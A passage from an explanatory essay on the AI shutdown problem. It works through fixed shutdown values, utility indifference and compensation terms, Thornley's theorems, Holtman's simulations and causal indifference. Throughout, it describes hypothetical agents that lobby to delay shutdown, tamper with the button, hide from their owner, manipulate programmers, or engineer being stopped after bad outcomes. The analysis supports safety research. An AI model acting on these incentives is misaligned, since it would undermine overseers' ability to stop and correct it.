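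Choosing the fixed value more carefully at the start would not help. Suppose the agent holds a lottery ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning. Its task would be worth 1,000 with the prize money and 10 without it. Before the draw, the task has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 10 = 19.9, so the designers set the value of stopping at 19.9. The two values are equal until the draw and unequal afterwards, whichever way it goes. If the ticket loses, as it does ninety-nine times in a hundred, the task is worth 10 and stopping is worth 19.9. If the ticket wins, the task is worth 1,000, and the agent would give up more than 400 units of that to lower the probability of a request to stop from 0.5 to 0.1. Setting the value of stopping at 1,000, the best possible result, makes the values equal only if the agent wins. Unless and until it wins, it has a very strong reason to try to be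 stopped.

If the value of stopping is a fixed number, designers can keep good news from making the task worth more than stopping by choosing a task with a maximum value and setting the value of stopping equal to it. If one cup of tea is worth 10 and no cup can be worth more, nothing the robot learns will raise the value of its task above that of stopping, and it never has a reason to prevent the request. It can still have a reason to cause the request when it doubts it will succeed. If raising the probability of a request from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the task's expected value by 1, the robot does so whenever it is less than 97.5% sure of success. Some designers might accept an agent that wants to stop when it doubts it will succeed, provided it could stop harmlessly. For an open-ended task such as making paperclips, it is also unclear what the maximum would be. Soares and colleagues can be sure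 of a maximum because their agent has only finitely many actions to choose from. If a real designer picked some astronomical number of paperclips, every outcome the agent could realistically expect would be worth far less than stopping.

A fixed value for stopping may no longer equal the value of finishing, even when nothing in the world has changed. Soares and colleagues note that doubling every score in a utility function leaves the agent's preferences among bets unchanged. Suppose an engineer doubles the task utility but forgets to double the shutdown utility. Without a shutdown button, the agent would behave as before. With one, finishing the task is now worth 20 and being asked to stop is still worth 10, so the agent would prefer not to be asked.

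### Any improvement breaks the tie

The problem doesn't depend on the particular examples or numbers. Suppose the robot cares at all about the quality of tea and is exactly indifferent between making a certain cup and being stopped. Because it prefers better tea, it would rather make a slightly better cup than be stopped, and it would rather be stopped than make a slightly worse one. Being stopped can therefore be exactly as good, to the robot, as only one grade of cup.

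Thornley's Second Theorem makes this precise. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery assigns probabilities to whole courses of events, including the agent's own actions. It has three premises:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
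- Option Set Independence: how the agent ranks two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.

Suppose such an agent has no preference between X and Y. In general this could mean one of two things. The agent might be indifferent, finding each at least as good as the other, or it might have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, finding neither at least as good as the other. The difference shows up when someone improves one of the options. Any improvement, however small, turns indifference into a preference, but a gap can survive an improvement. Completeness rules out gaps, so this agent must be indifferent. By transitivity, it then prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X. The same holds with X and Y exchanged. (Some later proposals give up completeness for exactly this reason.)

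Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent that can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. If a short run tied with two long runs, the long runs would have to tie with each other, but the agent prefers the one with more facts. So the agent prefers one length of run to the other in at least 30 pairs. Thornley admits that the example is "unduly precise", since a useful agent only needs to generally prefer more facts. But a looser pattern of preferences would still leave many pairs in which the agent prefers one length to the other.

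A fixed equal value reaches the same limit in a slightly different way. It gives all six short runs a single value, so they can tie with only one long run. The agent then has a preference in the other 30 pairs, and the choice of value affects which way those preferences go. If the designers follow equation (10) and match the value to a long run with 5 facts, the agent prefers being stopped in all 30. If they match it to a long run with 3 facts, the agent prefers being stopped in 18 and carrying on in 12.

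### From a preference to an act

A preference about being stopped matters only if the agent acts on it. By Thornley's First Theorem, it reliably will if influencing the button is free and the agent meets six conditions. Transitivity and Option Set Independence are two of them, and the other four are:

- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses those predictions to assess its present actions.
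- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care in itself whether it tried to influence the button.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between X and Y, moving probability from one to the other leaves it indifferent.

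An agent that satisfies Backward Induction can treat each action as a gamble between the button being pressed and not being pressed. If the agent also satisfies Better Chances, it picks the action most likely to bring about the case it prefers.

An agent that maximises expected utility with a fixed equal value meets the conditions of both theorems, unless its task utility also scores the attempt to interfere. It satisfies Option Set Independence because its designers chose the number in advance. Thornley thinks recalculating the number, as the compensation term does, would violate that premise. With a fixed number, even a slightly better task makes the agent prefer not to be stopped, and it will act on that preference if it can influence the request without losing any utility.

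Influence usually isn't free, and Thornley's Third Theorem deals with agents that would have to give something up. It keeps completeness, transitivity and Option Set Independence. It also assumes that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when the button is pressed, and that it is patient, in the sense that it will sometimes accept less now for enough more later. Thornley considers a fact-finding agent for which one step of running without discovering anything, followed by shutdown, is exactly as good as shutting down a step earlier. This is an equal valuation of a modest kind. The agent is also patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first. The argument then takes three lines:

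1. The agent prefers finding 0 facts and then 101 to finding 50 and then 0, with shutdown after the second step in both cases.
2. It is indifferent between finding 50 and then 0 before shutting down, and finding 50 and shutting down at once.
3. So it prefers finding 0 and then 101 to finding 50 and shutting down at once.

The agent would forgo 50 facts to stay on for the second step. The same indifference can also give it a reason to prefer shutdown. Suppose a retraction counts as minus one fact, and the agent prefers 50 facts followed by none to 60 facts followed by 25 retractions. It then also prefers 50 facts followed by immediate shutdown to 60 facts followed by 25 retractions, so it would give up 10 facts at the first step to be shut down before the second.

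In Thornley's general proof, a patient agent that prefers carrying on will in some cases give something up to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers being shut down will in some cases give something up to cause the button to be pressed. An exactly indifferent agent will do either, depending on the case. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. These results are about which outcomes the agent prefers, and Thornley says only that they "suggest" a willingness to use resources to influence the button. Whether the agent would actually do so depends on its opportunities.

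### Near-equality and the cost of influence

The number doesn't have to produce an exact tie. If the agent must give up something it values to influence the request, a small preference about being stopped won't be worth acting on. Soares and colleagues accept this in a footnote to equation (10), adding that the less the agent has to give up, the closer the number must be to the right one.

With the running example's probabilities, an act that reduces task value by χ units gives a safe range from 10 − 2.25χ to 10 + 0.25χ.

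| Cost of influencing the request | Safe values for stopping | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 to 10.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7.75 to 10.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.775 to 10.025 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 9.9775 to 10.0025 | 0.025 |

The range is always 2.5 times as wide as the value the agent loses by influencing the request, whatever the task is worth. If the task is worth 10,000 and the agent loses 1 by influencing the request, stopping must be worth between 9,997.75 and 10,000.25. The designers then have to set the value of stopping within a range whose width is 0.025% of the task's value.

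Equality is also near the edge of the range, so designers who expect to make mistakes should aim lower. At a cost of 1, the middle of the range is 9. If an agent gets 9 for stopping, the value of its task can rise or fall by up to 1.25 before it interferes with the request. At a cost of 0.1, the best value for stopping is 9.9, and the task's value can change by only 0.125. The small margin above 10 disappears if the agent can make the request certain, because the cost of doing so then never counts. Any value above 10 then gives the agent a reason to get itself stopped, even if it sacrifices the entire task.

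For a weak agent and a well-guarded button, near-equality may be a sensible precaution. Locks and supervision make it harder for the agent to influence whether the button is pressed. This widens the range in which influencing it isn't worth the effort, and a task that seldom changes in value will stay inside that range. But the range depends on the easiest effective method the agent can find, and a more capable agent will probably find easier ones. A household robot might only need to reassure its owner at the right moment.

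The robot can sometimes influence whether it is asked to stop without giving anything up. Suppose two routes to the kettle are equally short, but one passes the owner's chair, where she is more likely to notice the robot and ask it to stop. If a cup of tea is worth 10 and stopping is worth 9.9, the robot avoids her chair, but if stopping is worth 10.1, it walks past her.

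## An equal value recalculated for every plan

A fixed value for being stopped can match only one grade of cup. Designers can instead have the agent calculate the value separately for each plan it considers, setting it to whatever the agent would expect from that plan if nobody stopped it. Being stopped is then worth 10 under a plan that would yield a cup worth 10, and 9 under a plan that would yield a cup worth 9. The adjustment that sets this value is called a compensation term, and researchers call the whole design utility indifference.

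### Explosives and a chance event

The idea comes from Stuart Armstrong's 2010 report, *Utility indifference*, which Arbital describes as the first proposed solution to the shutdown problem. In Armstrong's scenario, nobody is sure what an AI wants, and someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow it up at the first hint that it is turning against people. An AI that expected this would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. An AI that didn't care whether the explosives went off could skip that step, and a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail. So if it did turn against people, it would probably leave them in control of the explosives.

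The easiest way to get this indifference would be to make destruction worth as much to the AI as successful defection, which would require the designers to know how much the AI values defection. Armstrong points out that if they knew this, they would set the value to zero or minus infinity and would not need the explosives. He therefore wanted a method that works on a utility function nobody understands.

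His method uses a chance event, X, with two outcomes, 0 and 1. The designers arrange things so that X = 1 very probably sets off the explosives. Armstrong then groups together all the possible worlds that have the same history up to X. In each group, U(E₁) is the average utility of the worlds where X = 1, and U(E₀) is the average for the worlds where X = 0. He leaves the utility u of every other world as it was, and gives each world ω where X = 1 a new utility:

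v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Suppose the AI expects an average utility of 50 if X = 0. If X = 1, it expects either 2 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 3. The rule adds 47 to both, making them 49 and 51, so their average is also 50. The AI still prefers 51 to 49, but it is now indifferent to how X turns out. Armstrong proves that, until X happens, the AI makes the same decisions whatever the probability that X = 1. He adds that people with only a crude, readable version of the AI's utility function could check that the two averages matched.

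He recommends a quantum measurement for X, partly because its probability would stay constant. He also wants to keep the AI from working out beforehand that X = 0 is impossible, because it would then have to average over worlds with a total probability of zero, which means dividing zero by zero.

A request to stop is a less convenient event, because the agent can influence its probability.

### Deriving the compensation term

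Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as a co-author, adapted the method to their three-step model. If no request comes, the agent gets task utility, U_N. If a request comes, it gets shutdown utility, U_S, plus a compensation term, f(a₁), which depends on the agent's first action but not on its last. They choose f so that, for every first action, the agent expects the same utility in both cases:

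E[U_N | no request; a₁] = E[U_S + f(a₁) | request; a₁]

Here E[U_N | no request; a₁] means the average task utility the agent expects after taking a₁, counting only the cases in which no request comes. For any given first action, f(a₁) is a single number, so it can be taken out of the average on the right. Rearranging gives

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no request; a₁] − E[U_S | request; a₁]

The first part is a bonus equal to the task value the agent loses by stopping. The second is a deduction (the paper calls it a penalty) equal to what stopping was already worth. With the tea robot's original values of 10 for a cup, 4 for stopping and 0 for carrying on after a request, the compensation is 10 − 4 = 6. Adding this to both values after a request makes stopping worth 10 and carrying on worth 6, so the robot still stops when its owner asks.

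| Situation | Task if no request | Stopping, before compensation | Compensation | Stopping, after compensation | Carrying on after a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary cup | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Guests are coming | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| The milk is sour | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| A programmer adds 100 to both shutdown values | 10 | 104 | −94 | 10 | 6 |

Both parts are necessary. With only the bonus, stopping would be worth 14 in the first row, so the robot would try to provoke a request. With only the deduction, stopping would be worth 0, so the robot would try to prevent one.

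The term f can be calculated even though it depends on what the agent will do after a request, which depends on U, which itself contains f. Once a request has come, the agent is choosing only its final action, and f adds the same amount to each option, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent therefore picks the final action with the highest shutdown utility. That action can be worked out without knowing f, and f can then be calculated from it. The same reasoning proves Theorem 3 of the paper, which states that an agent that observes a request acts exactly as if it cared only about shutdown utility.

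In a longer task, the agent would need a separate bonus and deduction for every possible sequence of actions and observations so far. Soares and colleagues mention this in a footnote but leave it out of their model.

### Why the agent gives up nothing to change the odds

Let v(a₁) stand for the task utility the agent expects after a₁ if no request comes. If a request does come, it expects

E[U_S | request; a₁] + v(a₁) − E[U_S | request; a₁] = v(a₁)

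The two shutdown terms cancel, so the agent expects v(a₁) in both cases. The expected utility of the first action is then

p(no request; a₁) × v(a₁) + p(request; a₁) × v(a₁) = v(a₁)

because the two probabilities add up to 1. The chance of a request has dropped out altogether. This is Theorem 4: of any two first actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher v. It won't give up any task value, however little, merely to make a request more or less likely.

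In the running example, the task is worth 10 and influencing the request reduces that by 1. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. Preventing the request is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9, and provoking it is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 9 = 9. If the robot learns that guests are coming, leaving the button alone is worth 20 and influencing the request is worth 19. If the milk turns out sour, the figures are 5 and 4. With a fixed value of 10 for stopping, the robot had a reason to interfere in both situations.

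Compensation also removes the robot's incentive to wreck the kitchen. Suppose the robot can raise the chance of a stop request to 0.9999 by doing damage worth −1,000. With the fixed value, this plan scores 0.0001 × (−1,000) + 0.9999 × 10, or about 9.9, nearly as much as a perfect cup of tea. With compensation it scores −1,000, because being stopped is worth only what finishing the plan would have been worth.

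The word "merely" matters, though, because the robot may still block its owner's view for some other benefit. Suppose shutting the kitchen door keeps a draught off the flame and improves the tea from 10 to 10.1. The robot shuts the door, and its owner can no longer see what it is doing. It gains nothing from her not seeing, but it also has no reason to keep the door open for her. If two routes to the kettle are equally short and only one passes her chair, the robot is indifferent between them, and the theorem doesn't determine which it will take.

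### The premise that compensation gives up

Thornley's argument against equal values relied on the premise that being stopped has a single place in the agent's ranking. Compensation avoids the argument by making the value of being stopped depend on the plan and on what the agent could otherwise have achieved.

Suppose the robot's owner stops it at the same moment in two kitchens, one with fresh milk and one with sour, and it puts down the same kettle in the same way. Being stopped is worth 10 in the first kitchen but 5 in the second, because those are the values of the cups it would have gone on to make. This breaks Thornley's premise of Option Set Independence, because the ranking now depends on what else the agent could have done. In his fact-finding agent example, a short run could tie with only one of the six long runs. Under compensation, it ties with whichever long run the agent would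 otherwise have had.

Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants from the agent. Under most theories of rational choice, it is odd to value the same interruption differently depending on how much milk was in the fridge. But the designers want an agent that doesn't try to influence whether it is asked to stop, and they may not mind if its preferences look strange.

### Acting as if no request will come

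The agent ranks its first actions by v alone, so before it observes whether the button has been pressed, it acts exactly like an agent that cares only about its task and believes that nobody will press the button (Theorem 5). If no request comes, it continues to act this way.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, explain this kind of "effective disbelief" with a coin. Suppose an agent gets the same reward whenever the coin lands heads, whatever it has done. Like someone certain of tails, it will bet on tails at any odds, because it loses nothing if the coin lands heads. They prove that fixing the reward for an event is equivalent to this kind of disbelief when the agent can't influence the event's probability. If the tea robot couldn't influence its owner's requests, a fixed value for stopping would therefore be enough to make it act as if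 none would come. Compensation produces the same behaviour when the robot can influence them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also use compensation to move an agent from one goal to another. Their example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to the people wearing them. The robot loses a point if it asks for identification or if a human check, which happens 1% of the time, finds a mistake. Later it gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. If it simply adds up these rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, because this earns an average of 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.5 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke add a correction when the robot moves from the door to the bar. The correction adds the reward the robot could still have expected under the old goal and subtracts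 the reward it expects under the new one. The robot then gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands, so it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and it still serves drinks properly afterwards.

An agent that ignores the possibility of a request will not prepare for one. A tea robot that is 99% sure its owner will interrupt still opens a new packet of tea. It would be equally unconcerned about setting up machinery that nobody could halt. It may also see a use in building an arm that presses the stop button after bad luck.

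Carey and Everitt work out what else has to be true before utility indifference gives people control. They assume a large enough penalty for running on after a request, and they list four conditions:

- Any plan that is best on the assumption that no request will come must leave the person ready to ask for shutdown whenever she should.
- Any such plan must also leave the agent able to shut down.
- Both instructions, to stop and to continue, must always have some chance of being given.
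- Shutting down must never do harm.

Under these conditions, the agent obeys every request that arises. But the first two conditions assume much of what designers wanted indifference to achieve. An agent with no reason to deceive its owner may still leave her badly informed, perhaps because explaining itself would take time from the task.

### Equal to what?

"What the agent would expect if it were not stopped" is ambiguous when the agent can choose whether to go anywhere near the button. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, compares two readings. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which an AI learns what a person values by observing her.)

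In Carey's game, a person gives instructions to an AI that has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. The person can gain at most 2. But in 5% of games, a faulty AI that carries on loses her 50, which reduces her average by 2.5. If the AI has to pass through a state where a shutdown instruction reliably works, she can choose instructions that earn her 0.9 on average. Carey then gives the AI a way around that state.

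On the first reading, shutting down is worth whatever the AI would expect to get once it had reached the button. The AI therefore has no objection to being shut down there, but it still compares going to the button with going around it. It goes to the button and shuts down when told if the detour would leave it slightly worse off. If the detour would leave it slightly better off, it goes around, and no set of instructions gives the person a positive result on average.

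Suppose the tea robot's owner is certain to stop it if it passes her chair. The tea it would make by that route is worth 10, so being stopped there is also worth 10. A route behind the sofa leads past a tin of better tea and yields a cup worth 10.1, so the robot goes that way. The 2015 formula gives the same result if the choice of route is the first action, because under Theorem 4 the agent chooses the action with the higher v.

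On the second reading, shutting down gives the agent the value it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether. Being stopped at the chair is then worth 10.1, the same as the tea it could make by going behind the sofa, so the robot gains nothing by either avoiding its owner or passing her. Carey objects that an agent kept exactly indifferent will often have no defined choice. If designers had it defer to a person whenever two options tied, it would be asking for instructions much of the time, because its options would tie whenever it could affect the chance of a shutdown. There would then be little point in giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

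### The car factory with compensation

Holtman also tested compensation in the simulated car factory, this time keeping the reward for an electric car at 1 both before and after the press. He varied how far each act of lobbying moved the press, from a fifth of a time step to five steps.

Without compensation, the agent lobbied for a later press at all of these strengths. When each act of lobbying delayed the press by five steps, the agent lobbied once every five steps, so people never pressed the button. With compensation, it built petrol cars for six steps, let people press the button on schedule, and then switched to electric cars, no matter how long lobbying could have delayed the press.

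Setting the post-press reward for electric cars to exactly 2 had also stopped the lobbying, but the designers would have to build in that number before starting the agent. If people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about the number instead. Holtman credits Armstrong with seeing that the agent can calculate the balancing value itself when people press the button.

The exact form of the calculation matters. The 2015 formula uses the agent's expected value given that no press comes. Holtman's agent predicts its toy world perfectly, so just before a press it assigns "no press" a probability of zero. The expected value is then undefined, for the same reason that worried Armstrong in 2010. When Holtman had the simulator use zero for the undefined value, the agent again lobbied for a later press.

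He then tried leaving out the conditions about whether a press comes. This agent behaved well when lobbying was weak, but when lobbying was strong, it lobbied for an earlier press. Its formula went back one step and counted the last batch of cars again. Nine petrol cars are worth 18 under the old goal and −18 under the new one, so the agent received a spurious bonus of 36 at the press. Because it valued early rewards more than late ones, it lobbied to get the bonus sooner. The version that worked starts counting from the state of the world when people press the button.

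In the working version, the agent plans as if no press will come, and this can lead to waste. In one run, it stopped production for a step to build a line that made 20 petrol cars at a time instead of 10. It did this in the last step before the press, so it never used the new line. In another run, it declined to raise its electric output from 10 cars to 15 or 20, although it would build only electric cars after the sixth step. Holtman accepts this waste for the sake of safety. He also warns that it is only approximately true that "the agent believes nobody will press the button", since its calculations contain an exact forecast of the press, and this forecast affects what it does in some unusual cases.

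### When the task itself favours tampering

Compensation removes the value of influencing the request, but not any other reason the agent has for touching the button. Holtman gave the agent one chance to press or disable the button, and varied how doing so affected the number of cars it built in that step. If tampering reduced output by 1%, the agent left the button alone. If tampering had no effect on output, the agent was indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone. If tampering increased output by 1%, the agent always tampered, but was indifferent between pressing and disabling.

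Holtman thinks designers can usually ensure that tampering uses resources. In one of his designs, a remote centre keeps sending the agent signed permission to continue, and people "press the button" by telling the centre to stop sending it. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key. He would also penalise the agent for letting anything enter a protected zone around its hardware, though he admits that the agent might find loopholes in the definition of the zone.

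Guarding the button is easier with compensation than without it, because designers only have to make tampering lose the agent slightly more than it happens to gain for the task. Carey is less confident that they can do this, because an agent might find another use for the button's parts or computing power and come out slightly ahead. Holtman seems right about a well-guarded piece of hardware. But a household robot influences requests to stop mostly through its owner, and nobody can guard everything she sees and hears. If shutting a door made the tea slightly better, the robot would have a reason to shut it, even if that kept her from noticing something that would make her ask it to stop.

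## Arranging for the request to follow bad luck

Under compensation, the agent ranks its first actions by v(a₁), the task value it expects if no request comes. Because this average leaves out the cases where a request comes, the agent can raise it without doing the task any better. It can arrange for a request to come whenever the task goes badly, which removes the bad cases from the average. A school could raise its average exam mark in the same way, by sending its weakest pupils home on the day of the exam.

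Soares and colleagues found this flaw in their own design and illustrated it with a coin.

### The coin and the arm

Someone is about to toss a fair coin. The task will be worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the agent can't influence the toss. It will observe both the result and whether the button has gone down. It can just watch, or it can first build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

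If the agent only watches, the absence of a press gives it no information about the coin. The chance of heads, given no press, is 0.5, and the plan is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If the agent builds the arm, the chance of heads given no press is the probability of heads without a press, divided by the total probability of no press:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1

The arm rules out tails without a press, so that outcome has probability 0. The plan is therefore worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, and the agent builds the arm.

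The arm doesn't affect the coin, which still lands tails half the time. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent stops. The agent would have got 0 if it had carried on, but it values this case at 10 too, because the compensation term depends on the plan and not on how the coin lands.

This is consistent with the theorem that the agent gives up nothing merely to change the odds of a request. It wouldn't give up anything for an arm that pressed the button at random, but an arm that presses after tails raises v. If building this arm lowered the task's value after heads by x, the plan would be worth 10 − x, and the agent would still build it for any x below 5.

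| Device attached to the button | Chance that it presses | Chance of heads, given no press | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Presses at random, half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Presses on tails | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Should press on tails, but jams half the time | 0.25 | 0.67 | 6.7 |
| Presses on heads | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If people also press the button now and then for reasons unconnected with the coin, the last two columns stay the same.

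### One chance in a hundred

The same reasoning applies however unlikely the good outcome is. Soares and colleagues warn that it could lead an agent to take "wild gambles" and arrange for its button to be pressed in all but the best outcomes. They give no figures, but an invented case shows how bad such gambles can be.

Suppose the agent can choose between a guaranteed 10 and a 1% chance of 100, with nothing otherwise. The gamble alone is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1, a tenth of the guaranteed option. But if the agent can attach an arm that presses the stop button whenever the gamble loses, the button goes unpressed only when the gamble wins. The agent therefore values this plan at 100 and takes the gamble. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, it loses and stops, and the people who wanted the task done get nothing.

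An agent with a fixed value of 10 for stopping would also prefer the gamble, but only narrowly, since its expected value would be 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, compared with 10. Recalculating the value makes the problem much worse, because being stopped becomes worth more as the prize grows.

The arm doesn't have to be perfect. If it fails after one loss in twenty, the chance of no press is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595, and the plan is worth 1 / 0.0595, or about 16.8, which is still more than 10. The gamble remains the better plan as long as the arm works after at least 91% of losses.

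Unreliable machinery does limit how bad a gamble the agent would accept. With a perfect arm, the agent would give up the sure 10 for a one-in-a-million chance of 11, but not if the arm failed more than about once in ten million losses. The limit therefore depends partly on how reliably the agent can tie the request to its losses, and a more capable agent can probably do this more reliably.

### When the agent can't reach the button

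Keeping the button out of the agent's reach doesn't remove this incentive. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent may commit in advance to doing something destructive whenever things go less well than they could, so that people stop it in those cases.

Suppose the tea robot makes a good cup, worth 10, 70% of the time and a weak cup, worth 4, the other 30%. A cup is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 on average. The robot could program itself to smash the crockery whenever the tea turns out weak. If its owner always asks it to stop when she hears the noise, the cup is good whenever she makes no request, and the plan is worth 10.

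The broken crockery doesn't lower this figure, because it occurs only in cases the average leaves out. Adding a penalty for damage to the robot's shutdown utility wouldn't help either, because the compensation term cancels the penalty.

If the owner sometimes fails to react, the damage counts in those cases. If she stops the robot after nine smashes in ten, it prefers smashing as long as the outcome is no worse than about −34. If she stops it after ninety-nine in a hundred, the limit falls to about −412. The robot will therefore plan to do more harm to alert her when she is more dependable.

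The robot has to commit to its plan before it knows how the tea will turn out, because in a longer task designers would recalculate the compensation after each observation. Once the robot had seen the weak cup, being stopped would be worth only 4, the same as carrying on, so smashing the crockery would gain it nothing. This makes the danger somewhat easier to look for, since the plan must exist in some form before the bad luck. But the robot might put the plan in a machine it builds or in an arrangement with somebody else.

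### Removing requests that follow good luck

The agent also has an incentive to remove an arm that someone else has built to press the button on heads. With the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only on tails, so the agent's plan is worth 0. Removing the arm raises the plan's value to 5, so the agent will give up almost 5 units of task value to remove it.

In a realistic case, the "arm" might be the programmers' own caution. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of gaining access to a large amount of computing power, which would make its task worth 100. Otherwise, the task is worth 10. If the programmers always stop the agent when it gets the extra power, its plan is worth 10. If it can persuade them not to, the plan is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. Soares and colleagues say that such an agent would have an incentive to modify the programmers' tendency to stop it.

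These may be the requests that matter most, because a mistake in the untrusted task utility could do great harm when it scores one outcome far above all others. Dealing with the programmers in this way would break the requirement not to prevent requests, while the arm that presses on tails breaks the requirement not to cause them.

### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to what evidential decision theory recommends. According to that theory, a person should judge an act by how well she could expect things to go if she learned she had done it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised the theory in 1981 for promoting "an irrational policy of managing the news".

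For example, seeing a therapist is evidence that someone is anxious, because anxious people are more likely to see therapists. A person who stays away from therapists for this reason avoids bad news about herself, but doesn't become less anxious. Causal decision theory, which Lewis defended, tells her to consider only what her visit would cause.

The coin example isn't quite the same. Building the arm is no evidence that the coin will land heads, because the chance is 0.5 either way, so someone who followed evidential decision theory and only wanted heads would have no reason to build it. But once the arm is in place, the absence of a press is evidence of heads.

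Suppose a woman asks a friend to call her if her lottery ticket loses. If the phone stays silent after the draw, she has good reason to think she has won, but the arrangement doesn't change her chance of winning. An agent with a compensation term would plan as if the phone were certain to stay silent, so it would value the arrangement as highly as winning the lottery. In the same way, it treats a commitment to press the button after bad luck as if it prevented that bad luck.

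### Giving the request a fixed weight

One might blame all this on the agent's planning as if no request will come. Arbital considers an agent that always gives the request some weight in its plans, such as 0.25, whatever its real probability. The agent scores a plan as

0.75 × (expected task utility, given no request) + 0.25 × (expected shutdown utility, given a request)

Since the weights never change, the agent gains nothing just from making a request more or less likely.

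Arbital tests this rule on an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits itself to pressing it if the asteroid strikes, and only then. Suppose the task is worth 100 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it hits, stopping is worth 10 either way, and the rule gives a weight of 0.75 to the case without a request and 0.25 to the case with one. If the agent leaves the button alone, it scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25. If it makes the commitment, the asteroid always misses when there is no request, so the agent scores 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5. It behaves as if it had cut the chance of a strike from 99% to 25%.

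Likewise, an agent with the fixed weight could buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning. With the compensation term, it would act as if it were certain to win, so the fixed weight only reduces the error.

Making the shutdown utility depend on the asteroid wouldn't help. If stopping is also worth 100 when the asteroid misses and 0 when it hits, the agent scores 1 with the button left alone and 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75 with the commitment. The fixed weights keep the agent from shifting probability between "request" and "no request", but it can still choose which events go with each, so it puts the asteroid strike in the cases with the smaller weight. Arbital compares a button used this way to an "outcome pump".

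Another variant sets the weight to the request's actual probability. The agent looks for a plan that is best at some fixed weight and that also makes the request exactly that likely. In the asteroid case, it may never find one. If the agent starts with a weight of 10%, its best plan is to press the button if the asteroid strikes, which makes a press 99% likely. At a weight of 99%, its best plan is to press the button if the asteroid misses, which makes a press 1% likely. At a weight of 1%, the first plan is best again.

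### A request set from outside

Soares and colleagues thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but left the details to later work. The main proposal comes from Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor. In *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, they describe an agent that maximises its reward signal but ignores any effect it could have by rewriting the program that issues the reward. If the ignored channel is the button, the agent evaluates each plan as if someone outside the situation had decided whether the request comes. (*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* describes a close alternative that treats the ignored variable as independent of what the agent does.)

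Carey and Everitt call the resulting design causal indifference. Its agent picks the plan with the highest total of

E[U_N | do(no request)] + E[U_S | do(request)]

The "do" means that someone sets the request, rather than that the agent observes it. If the agent sees that the arm hasn't pressed the button, it can infer that the coin landed heads. But if somebody is holding the button up by force, the agent can't infer anything about the coin from the button's position. The first term is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 with or without the arm, so the agent won't build an arm that takes anything away from its task. The gamble is again worth 1, compared with a sure 10, and the asteroid has a 99% chance of striking no matter what the agent does with the button.

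Everitt and colleagues' results in *Agent Incentives* explain why this works. When the request is set from outside, the agent's action no longer affects it, so the agent no longer has an instrumental control incentive on the request.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses the same idea for an agent with a terminal through which people can change its reward function. An agent that plans with an accurate model of the terminal would rather type in a reward function worth 10^10000 than make 10 paperclips. Holtman has the agent plan with an altered model, in which later signals from the terminal don't affect its reward, so it makes the paperclips.

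The worry about this reply is that the agent now acts on a false picture of the world. In a case from a reader's comment on Olah and Taylor's proposal, an opponent always matches the agent's choice, so the agent gets 0. But the agent ignores this link, so it expects 0.5 from choosing at random. Taylor's *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) describes two further failures, in which hidden mechanisms very rarely jam the button or press it on their own, and the agent cares only about what happens in those rare cases.

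In those cases, whether the button goes down doesn't depend on whether anyone pushes it, so the agent will accept bets that make sense only if this is always true. A neighbour who sees the owner reaching for the button could bet the agent that the button will go down, and would almost always win. The second, more serious failure is that people who push a jammed button may then try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. The agent cares about its task in exactly these cases, so it has a reason to manipulate people beforehand into not resisting. Taylor considers telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but calls this brittle and unrealistic.

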